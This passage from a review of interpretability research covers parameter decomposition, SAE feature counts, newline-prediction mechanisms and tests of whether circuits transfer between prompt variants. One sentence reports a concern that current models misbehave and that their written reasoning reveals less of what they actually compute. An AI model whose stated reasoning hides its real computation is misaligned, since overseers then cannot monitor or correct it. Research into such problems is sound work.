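with one term per component c. The vector v_c determines what the component reads from the input, and u_c determines what it writes to the output. The number g_c is its causal importance at that token, and the component counts as active only if g_c is above zero. Several components can be active at once, so a polygenic token poses no difficulty.

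Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this approach to all the layers of a language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters trained on the Pile. Earlier work had reached only toy transformers and a single layer of GPT-2 small. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), has four aims:

- The components should add up to the original weights.
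- Each input should need as few of them as possible.
- The output should stay the same when any combination of the other components is partly or wholly removed.
- Each component should be as simple as possible.

SPD checks the third aim with random removals, while VPD searches for the removals that do the most damage. The difference matters when supposedly unneeded components cancel each other out. Suppose there are hundreds of pairs in which one component adds 1 to a score and the other subtracts 1. Random removals produce errors that largely cancel too, but VPD's search can remove every component that subtracts and keep every one that adds, which shows that the output depended on both.

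The third aim should also discourage needless splitting. For example, a model might use one direction in its weights to add 1 to the score of a comma after any introductory word. A method that describes activations could replace it with two features, one for "however" and one for "therefore", each adding 1 in its own context. Two weight components couldn't each have the full effect, because they would add up to twice the original weight. If each had half the effect, every comma would need both components when one would be enough. Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting than with transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that imitate what a layer computes.

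The components in attention layers typically spanned several heads, so a list of important heads, which is how circuits are usually described, can fail to match the real divisions. One combination of components detects "it" followed by a form of "to be". Bushnaq and colleagues also traced circuits for choosing between "his" and "her" and for closing brackets. They edited some of the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and edits with predictable effects are better evidence of a mechanism than a readable list of examples.

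The number of these components still isn't the number of mechanisms. Each component belongs to one weight matrix, whereas a mechanism such as induction needs several matrices. The researchers therefore call the components subcomponents, and they devised a way to group them into full components. They seldom used it, because the subcomponents were usually interpretable alone. In their analysis of "it" followed by a form of "to be", two pairs of subcomponents played largely overlapping roles, so one function can also be counted more than once.

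VPD assumes that different inputs use different parts of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues state this assumption and argue that a network without such parts could not be decomposed at all. They also note that one must first accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist in realistic networks. A successful decomposition makes the assumption more plausible, but the method is designed to find sparse parts.

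### How the resolution affects the count

The number of groups in each method depends partly on the settings.

| Method | What it sorts | Groups per input | What sets the number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Feature Circuits* | Tokens, by activations, effects or gradients | One | Number of clusters, chosen by the analyst |
| Gordon and colleagues | Tokens, by the responses of attention heads | At most one | Conductance threshold and number of neighbours |
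| Chrisman and colleagues | Gradients towards another output | Several | Number of subnetworks, chosen by the analyst |
| Rosser | Gradients of instruction–response pairs | Several | Dictionary size and penalty on using many atoms |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | Weights | Several | Number of subcomponents allowed and penalty on using many |

SAEs show most clearly what happens as the limit rises. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The larger SAEs had features for more of the chemical elements, and elements mentioned often in the training data generally had their own feature at smaller SAE sizes than those mentioned rarely.

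This looks like the quantization model's ordered list, with common items first and a long tail of rare ones. All three dictionaries described the same finished model, so the list can't show the order in which that model learned the elements. Common elements come first because a small dictionary has room for only some concepts, and a feature for a common element removes more reconstruction error than one for a rare element. The result supports the idea that the model's activations contain many items of very different frequency. It is much weaker evidence about mechanisms, since the same heads could retrieve facts about both common and rare elements, as with capital cities.

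Larger dictionaries also divided concepts that smaller ones had already found. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. More features can therefore mean newly found rare concepts or finer divisions of old ones. Brill's trade-off between starting on a small cluster and improving the fit on a large one applies here too. If dividing a common concept reduces the error more than adding a rare one does, the extra features in a larger dictionary will go to the common concept, and the number of features will keep growing even if the model has no more concepts to find.

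One response is to merge features again. A circuit made of SAE features may have hundreds of nodes, and researchers often combine those with similar meanings by hand into "supernodes". *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) automates this step. It represents each feature by the model's internal states at the tokens where the feature is most active, then groups features whose sets of states are close together. For a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the result resembled an existing manual grouping. However, features with similar meanings may belong to different steps of the computation, even if they both concern Texas. A short list of supernodes therefore makes a circuit easier to read but does not give a corrected count of its parts.

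### The newline skill at several resolutions

Predicting newlines in text with a limited line width is a good test case because different methods have found this skill. Newlines formed one cluster in QDG and one in the work of Gordon and colleagues. In 2025, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, went further and traced the computation inside a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

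For this task, the model has to track line lengths and compare the space left on the current line with the length of the word it predicts will come next. If lines hold at most 70 characters and the current line has 66, a space and "cat" would just fit, but a space and "elephant" would not. The model receives tokens rather than single characters, so it also has to account for the length of each token.

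Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the number of characters so far in a line as a position on a curve in its activations. About ten SAE features together describe this curve, each most active over its own range of lengths, which overlaps with its neighbours' ranges. Attention heads then twist the curve so that the distance to the end of the line is easy to compute. The model represents that distance and the length of the next word in separate directions, so a simple boundary can separate the cases where it should start a new line from those where it shouldn't. Interventions on the activations confirmed that the model uses these representations.

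Counting features would give about ten skills here, but one cluster is probably closer to the truth, because the same steps apply at every line length. A larger dictionary might split the curve into twenty features without any change in the model. The ten features could still be mistaken for separate skills. One that is active around the fortieth character, for example, is sparse and easy to describe. The features would even have something like a tail of frequencies, because every line passes through the low counts and only long lines reach the high ones.

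Counting newline prediction as one mechanism is not exactly right either. The character count, the maximum width and the length of the next word are separate quantities, and the model could use each of them for other purposes. Newline prediction combines them, so it is better described as polygenic than as the work of an indivisible module. Even if each quantity has its own mechanism, a single circuit containing all of them could cover the whole behaviour.

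The curve also fits awkwardly with the idea of quanta that a network either has or lacks. A network could learn to place line lengths on the curve more and more precisely, which would gradually improve its newline predictions. The same could be true of other continuous quantities, such as dates or sizes. For these, the number of features would measure how finely a dictionary divides a curve, and there may be no correct number. Names and isolated facts have no obvious continuum between them, so a list of separate items suits them better.

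### The prospect of a complete account

Tracing this one skill took a detailed study, and an inventory of a whole model would require similar work for everything else the model does. Two of the leading industrial research teams have moved away from that goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it was turning from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical problems directly.

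Anthropic's team, whose members did much of the work on SAE features and on newlines, followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. That has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has shifted towards work that could improve AI safety within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. Translating internal activity into text has proved more tractable.

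The change is only indirect evidence about the number of mechanisms. A model with a few thousand intricate, overlapping mechanisms could be as hard to describe in full as one with millions of simple ones. Lindsey also gives reasons for the change that are unrelated to that number, including the growing need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and the concern that their written reasoning reveals less of what they compute.

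## How many circuits are found within a single behaviour

The direct test for circuit multiplicity is a transfer test between variants of one behaviour's prompts. Rai and colleagues ran such tests on 136 pairs of variants from four tasks:

- indirect object identification (IOI)
- entity binding, as in "The cup is in box A, the hat is in box B. Box A contains the", where the answer is "cup"
- addition
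- sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names

They tested GPT-2 small and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave each model only the tasks it could do reasonably well, so the addition results come from Llama alone.

### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues first checked what a standard circuit search returns when the prompts clearly need different mechanisms. They mixed 300 prompts from one task with 300 from another, kept the 5 per cent of edges with the highest average scores, and tested the resulting circuit on each task separately. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama:

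| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks are nearly useless on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit does at least as well as both. Of its edges, 28 per cent belong to both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only to the addition circuit, 55 per cent only to the entity-binding circuit and 2 per cent to neither. The search has joined two mechanisms together, and this can't be seen from the faithfulness scores, so high faithfulness cannot show that a behaviour has a single mechanism.

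The search does not always keep both mechanisms. With a cruder edge-scoring method, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks reached 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

The researchers also varied the proportions in steps of 10 per cent. In Llama, the mixed circuits generally stayed close to the single-task ones at every proportion. In GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88 per cent of the IOI circuit's faithfulness only when IOI prompts made up 30 per cent of the mixture. Every mixture contained at least 10 per cent of each task, so the experiment did not test rare mechanisms. In a behaviour with a tail exponent α of 0.4, only the two most common quanta would each apply to more than 10 per cent of the prompts.

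### Transfer between variants of one task

For the main experiment, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks. Some changed the complexity of the prompt, for example by naming three people instead of two or listing more boxes. Others changed its syntax, for example the order of the names, the phrasing of a sum, or which of eight listed items the question was about. A few changed the domain, replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y", or boxes labelled by letter with boxes described by colour. Each variant had 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it.

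Let f(C, D) be the faithfulness of circuit C on test prompts D. The circuit for variant i fails to transfer to variant j if

f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j) > max(ε_i, ε_j)

The left side is the shortfall compared with the circuit found on variant j itself. On the right, ε is a noise floor, an estimate of how much a circuit's measured faithfulness depends on the choice of test prompts. To calculate it, the researchers drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts and recorded the difference between the two faithfulness scores. They did this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences. The median floor was 0.056.

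| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. But entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, mainly because eight list positions make 28 pairs in each of two models. These pairs are drawn from the same few circuits, so they are not independent observations. Every sequence-completion pair transferred both ways, as one would expect if induction handles all the variants of that task.

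Most pairs transferred in one direction only, often from harder prompts to easier ones. In Llama, the circuit for two-person IOI sentences scored 0.57 on three-person sentences, while the three-person circuit scored 0.98 on both. A single mechanism with extra components for the harder cases would produce this pattern, but as Rai and colleagues point out, so would two partly overlapping mechanisms.

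Some of the failures are tiny. No addition circuit fell short by more than about 0.03 on another variant, but the noise floors for addition were so low that two pairs still counted as one-way. Scores that are too high always count as successful transfers. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of eight items scored 1.98 on lists of two, meaning it favoured the right answer about twice as strongly as the full model did.

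### The seven pairs that failed both ways

Rai and colleagues think their best evidence for distinct mechanisms is the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred. Each bracketed number in the table is the score of the circuit found on the tested variant itself.

| Model | Variants A and B | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI with names; with letters | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) |
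| Qwen | IOI with names; with letters | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.66 (0.93) |
| Llama | IOI with names; with letters | 0.78 (0.92) | 0.79 (0.90) |
| Llama | IOI with three people; with an extra sentence | 0.91 (0.98) | 0.73 (0.98) |
| Qwen | Third item; eighth item | 0.39 (0.93) | 0.96 (1.08) |
| Qwen | Fourth item; eighth item | 0.63 (0.93) | 0.92 (0.98) |
| Llama | First item; eighth item | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.79 (0.97) |

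In three of these pairs, one of the circuits recovers more than 90 per cent of the full model's performance on the other variant. In Qwen, the eighth-item circuit scores 0.96 on questions about the third item, which counts as a failure only because the third-item circuit scores 1.08, above the full model. If transfer meant reaching 80 per cent of full performance, a common target in circuit searches, only four pairs would fail in both directions, and the two of those in Llama would narrowly miss the target in at least one direction.

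The difference between names and letters also depends on which name prompts the search used. The names circuit in the table came from sentences with both name orders. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found only on sentences that mention the giver first ("When John and Mary…") scored 0.85 on the two-order name prompts and 0.77 on letters. In Qwen, a circuit found on passive sentences scored 0.99 on names and 0.80 on letters. Neither search included letter prompts, so names and letters probably share much of their machinery, some of which the names circuit in the table may lack.

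### A gradual change along a list

Entity binding is the clearest example of circuits changing with the prompt. Each prompt lists eight items in eight boxes, and each of the eight variants asks about the item in a different position. Rai and colleagues compared the circuits by their Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in either. In Qwen, the similarity was between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring positions and fell steadily to 0.41 between the first and the eighth. For comparison, it averaged 0.58 for circuits found on separate halves of a single variant's prompts and would be about 0.03 for random sets of edges.

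If the model had one quantum for early items and another for late ones, the circuits should form two groups with a clear boundary. Discrete skills do not predict the gradual change, but they are compatible with it if several mechanisms contribute to every answer, in proportions that shift along the list. The predictions would then be polygenic, and counting one circuit per position would overstate the number of mechanisms. Earlier work that Rai and colleagues cite did find three interacting mechanisms in entity binding. Alternatively, the model may represent position on a continuous scale, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with the number of characters in a line.

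Faithfulness changed less smoothly than the edges did. In Qwen, the first-item circuit scored 0.80 on its own prompts and between 0.68 and 0.89 on items two to seven, but only 0.27 on item eight. The last item therefore seems to need something that the first-item circuit lacks. But the eighth-item circuit scored at least 0.86 at every position, which is hard to reconcile with a mechanism used only for the last item.

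### Grouping the prompts before the search

All these tests rely on variants that people thought of in advance. Rai and colleagues also tried to let the model's own computations divide the prompts, a method they call data-driven circuit discovery. It adds a grouping step to the usual search:

1. Score every edge separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the total score.
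3. Compress each pattern of marked edges to 20 numbers and group similar patterns with k-means.
4. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

This resembles clustering by gradients, but it starts from chosen behaviours, and each group's circuit can then be tested for transfer. When the prompts came from a mixture of different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. Each group's circuit had high faithfulness on prompts from its own task and close to zero on most others. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked about equally well on all the tasks.

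The number of groups can differ from the number of mechanisms, however. In GPT-2 small, the method divided sequence-completion prompts into three groups, although all the sequence-completion circuits transferred to one another. In Llama, it separated two-number sums, three-number sums and sums in words, but their circuits were nearly interchangeable. When the mixtures contained only variants of a single task, the automatic rule for choosing the number of groups typically chose about ten groups for two or three variants. The researchers therefore set the number of groups to the number of variants, so this part of the experiment could not show how many mechanisms there were.

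When given the right number, the method separated the two variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer both ways. Between 87 and 100 per cent of the prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with about 50 per cent for random groups. The circuits supported this division less well. Different circuits clearly served different variants in four of the seven pairs, and less clearly in a fifth. Random groups produced such a division in two pairs. On the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently beat random grouping.

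One case helps to explain some of the one-way transfers. The grouping could not distinguish lists punctuated with commas from those punctuated with full stops, but in Qwen the full-stop circuit scored only 0.53 on comma lists, against 1.10 for the comma circuit. The full-stop circuit scored only 0.45 even on its own prompts, so its failure to transfer probably reflects a poor circuit rather than a separate mechanism for commas.

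### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou and colleagues approached the question by changing the prompts in a way that should not change the mechanism. In their main task, copying, each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model must predict the target.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, and matched the bands for word length. They wrote a set of prompts from each band, plus a control set that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They then searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran the search three times per set in each model, with fresh prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits.

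Judging by edges alone, larger models might seem to develop separate copying mechanisms for common and rare words, as a long tail of skills would suggest. In every model, circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words. The share of edges that appeared under all five conditions fell from 65.5 per cent in the smallest model to 15.4 per cent in the largest.

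Bayat Makou and colleagues tested what the extra edges do by starting with the edges common to all five conditions and adding those found in only one band's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band the edges came from and by 73.3 points on the other bands. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the original band. The band-specific edges did nothing on their own, and only 1 to 2 per cent of them appeared in all three repeated searches.

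The edges found under at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Those found under all five recovered only 14 to 71 per cent, probably because the models have several routes to the same result. The search removes edges one at a time, and small differences between prompts determine which route survives.

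The researchers also intervened on the full models, without using the circuits, by replacing a model's internal state at the last position with its state on a prompt from another frequency band. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output then followed the other prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The models therefore seem to use the same mechanism for rare and common words. The one real effect of frequency was that they settled on their predictions in later layers when the words were rare.

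Circuits transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than in the other direction. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1 per cent accurate on more common words, while circuits found on more common words were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rarer ones. A gap this large would probably count as one-way transfer under Rai and colleagues' criterion. It also seems to fit a long-tail model, in which a circuit for common items should fail on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

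A second task, subject–verb agreement, supports that explanation. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" when a nearer noun had the opposite number to the subject. The circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger here, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The main result still held, as band-specific edges gave other bands 94 to 99 per cent of the benefit they gave their own. One-way transfer is therefore weak evidence for a second mechanism, especially when one circuit is larger than the other.

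How researchers test a circuit also affects what they find. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. In the copying task, this more generous test raised the strict core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. It can make an incomplete circuit look faithful, and it hides differences between circuits that use the same components but different connections.

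### Could the tests have detected separate mechanisms?

A failure to find specialised mechanisms means little if the tests could not have found them, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt selects one of two rules. Under one rule, the model finds the earlier occurrence of a query token and copies the token after it. Under the other, it ignores the rest of the prompt and answers from a table memorised in training.

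Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers ablated the attention heads in the last three of the four layers and, separately, the MLP blocks in those layers. In six models, ablating the heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse. These six models therefore had two mechanisms in largely separate components.

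The same search and transfer tests then found the separation in all six. Circuits from repeated searches on one rule had a Jaccard similarity of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. The similarity between circuits for the two rules was 0.21, and edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. Circuits averaged 58 per cent accuracy on the other rule's prompts, not far above the 50 per cent expected from choosing between the two rules' answers at random.

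The control makes it unlikely that the tests missed a clean division between two copying mechanisms. But Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the control's mechanisms are artificially well separated, and that detecting them does not guarantee that the tests would detect mechanisms that compete inside an ordinary language model. They estimate that the main experiment could also have missed advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. That experiment covered one family of models and one kind of variation, and its matched comparison left out the rarest words.

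Another limitation is that the circuits consist of edges between whole components, and each edge is kept or removed at all positions in the text together. Two mechanisms that use the same edges at different positions, or send different information along them, would look identical.

### Sentence templates

Changing the sentence pattern alters circuits much more than changing the words. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* took 1,000 prompts per task, written in several templates, and found a circuit for each prompt separately. It used a circuit size at which faithfulness was, on average, within 0.2 of 1. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. It also found template-dependent circuits in IOI and in a number-comparison task, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

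An overlap near zero is far more striking than the differences between frequency bands, where the average similarity never fell below 0.37. Noise in the search cannot easily explain it, because circuits within a group did resemble one another. But the researchers did not systematically test whether circuits from one group work on the other, so some of the difference could still come from the choice of route. In one case, they used a circuit from one sentence to encourage plural verbs in another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead, which suggests a real difference in function, at least for those two sentences.

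They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can appear in unlimited templates. This doesn't follow from the number of templates alone, since new templates might keep joining existing groups. The agreement templates fell into two groups, one of which contained several templates. The conclusion depends on whether the number of groups levels off as templates are added, which the experiments don't show.

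The researchers also examined models trained to have very few non-zero weights, hoping this would make templates share a circuit. Circuits for different templates did overlap more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The models may therefore just have been reusing the same few components for unrelated purposes.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, by Franco and colleagues, traces the flow of information in IOI separately for each prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and reports that the signals depend on the prompt template. The circuits fell into families, partly according to the order of the names. A name-mover head with the same general purpose in two families could carry entirely different signals in each. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that Franco and colleagues did not test whether the circuits transfer between families.

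Experiments by Rai and colleagues partly answer the question for name order. In Qwen, each order's circuit, when tested on the other order, scored within about 0.04 of that order's own circuit. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for sentences with the recipient first scored 0.52 on the opposite order, compared with 0.85 for that order's own circuit. The reverse transfer lost only 0.04. Both findings can be right, because a transfer test on whole edges cannot detect different signals on the same edge.

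### Many heuristics in one addition circuit

Scale also explains an apparent conflict over arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* describes a bag of heuristics, yet the addition circuits of Rai and colleagues transferred almost perfectly between adding two numbers and adding three, between symbols and words, and between different phrasings. Each MLP block is a single unit in these circuits, so a circuit that includes a block includes every heuristic in it, even those that weren't needed for the prompts used in the search.

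The variants also did not separate the heuristics. They changed the wording of a sum or the number of terms, and each variant contained many different sums, so all of them may have used much the same heuristics. Testing for multiple circuits here would require finding the neurons that matter for one kind of sum, such as those with answers ending in 5, and checking whether they are enough for sums with other endings.

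The transfer results also don't show whether the model uses each heuristic for its own small set of sums or uses most of the heuristics for most sums. In the second case, one large circuit could cover the behaviour.

### Several answers to one prompt

A behaviour's outputs can also vary while the prompt stays fixed. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They described each answer with a standard numerical representation of its meaning and a list of attributions, which estimate how strongly each feature active on the question favoured the words of the answer. The features came from transcoders rather than SAEs.

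Answers that were alike in meaning could have very different attributions, and answers that differed in meaning could have similar ones. Groups that looked clean by one measure were often poor by the other. Cho and colleagues therefore clustered the answers by both at once, minimising

H + β · [γ · D_meaning + (1 − γ) · D_attribution]

H is larger when the answers are spread over more clusters. The two D terms measure how far answers lie from the centres of their clusters. A larger β therefore gives more clusters, and γ sets the relative weight of meaning. For one question about who sang a song, raising β from 0.5 to 1 increased the number of clusters from three to nine. The first three differed mainly in style, such as whether the song title was in bold, and each included answers naming many different singers.

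To test causation, the researchers strengthened or weakened the 5 or 10 most important features of a typical answer in each cluster. The rank correlation between the strength of this change and the model's preference for the cluster's answers averaged 0.20 to 0.35, depending on the settings. It was close to zero for clusters based on meaning alone. The features therefore affect the answers in their clusters, but only moderately, and Cho and colleagues caution that such tests don't prove that only these features matter.

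This is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than the title suggests. All 500 answers follow the same question, so the model's internal state on that question is identical for all of them. The attributions differ because they measure which parts of that shared state make particular words more likely. Like gradients, they depend on the output tokens, so the attributions for two phrasings of one answer can differ for that reason alone. The results do not show how many circuits a behaviour needs, but they are a good reason not to treat a circuit for one chosen answer as the explanation of all answers with the same meaning.

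### Which changes affected the mechanism

The results differ by the kind of change to the prompts.

| What changed | Behaviour | Effect on the extracted graph | Effect on function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the words | Copying, subject–verb agreement | Clear in copying, but mostly noise between repeated searches | Little or none |
| Length of the pattern to match | Sequence completion | Moderate | None detected |
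| Phrasing, number of terms | Addition | Moderate to large | Losses of 0.03 at most |
| More people, an extra sentence | IOI | Moderate | Usually one-way transfer |
| Position of the item in the list | Entity binding | Gradual | Often one-way, with the sharpest failures at the last item |
| Letters in place of names | IOI | Large | Losses in both directions, though other name circuits transferred better |
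| Sentence template | Subject–verb agreement, IOI | Sometimes almost no overlap | Largely untested |

Changing the vocabulary is the clearest case where the extracted graph changed but the mechanism did not. Greater complexity seems to have extended a mechanism more often than it replaced it. The effect of syntax varied, since rephrasing a sum hardly mattered but asking about a different list position sometimes did. Replacing names with letters is the best candidate for a change of domain that altered the mechanism. But a new domain does not always do this, since in Llama, the circuits for boxes labelled by letter and by colour lost no more than 0.10 on each other's prompts.

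Differences in method may explain part of the contrast between the two main studies. Rai and colleagues ranked edges with a gradient-based method and measured logit differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues removed edges one at a time and measured accuracy. When they tried the gradient-based method on copying in the larger models, circuits of the same size kept only 2 to 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy. They still found no consistent advantage for a circuit on its own frequency band. Running both methods on the same template changes would show how many of the one-way transfers depend on the search method.

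Neither of these studies, nor the work on templates or sampled answers, measured whether the number of mechanisms follows a power law. Rai and colleagues compared two to eight hand-picked variants at a time, with equal numbers of prompts for each. To test whether the number of mechanisms grows with the number of prompts as predicted, researchers would have to merge circuits that transfer to one another and repeat the count on larger and larger natural samples.

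They would also need behaviours made up of unrelated items, whereas people can state a short rule for copying, addition, agreement, IOI and entity binding. Compute is another obstacle. The 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten each, so finding a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts the same way would take around 10,000 GPU-hours.
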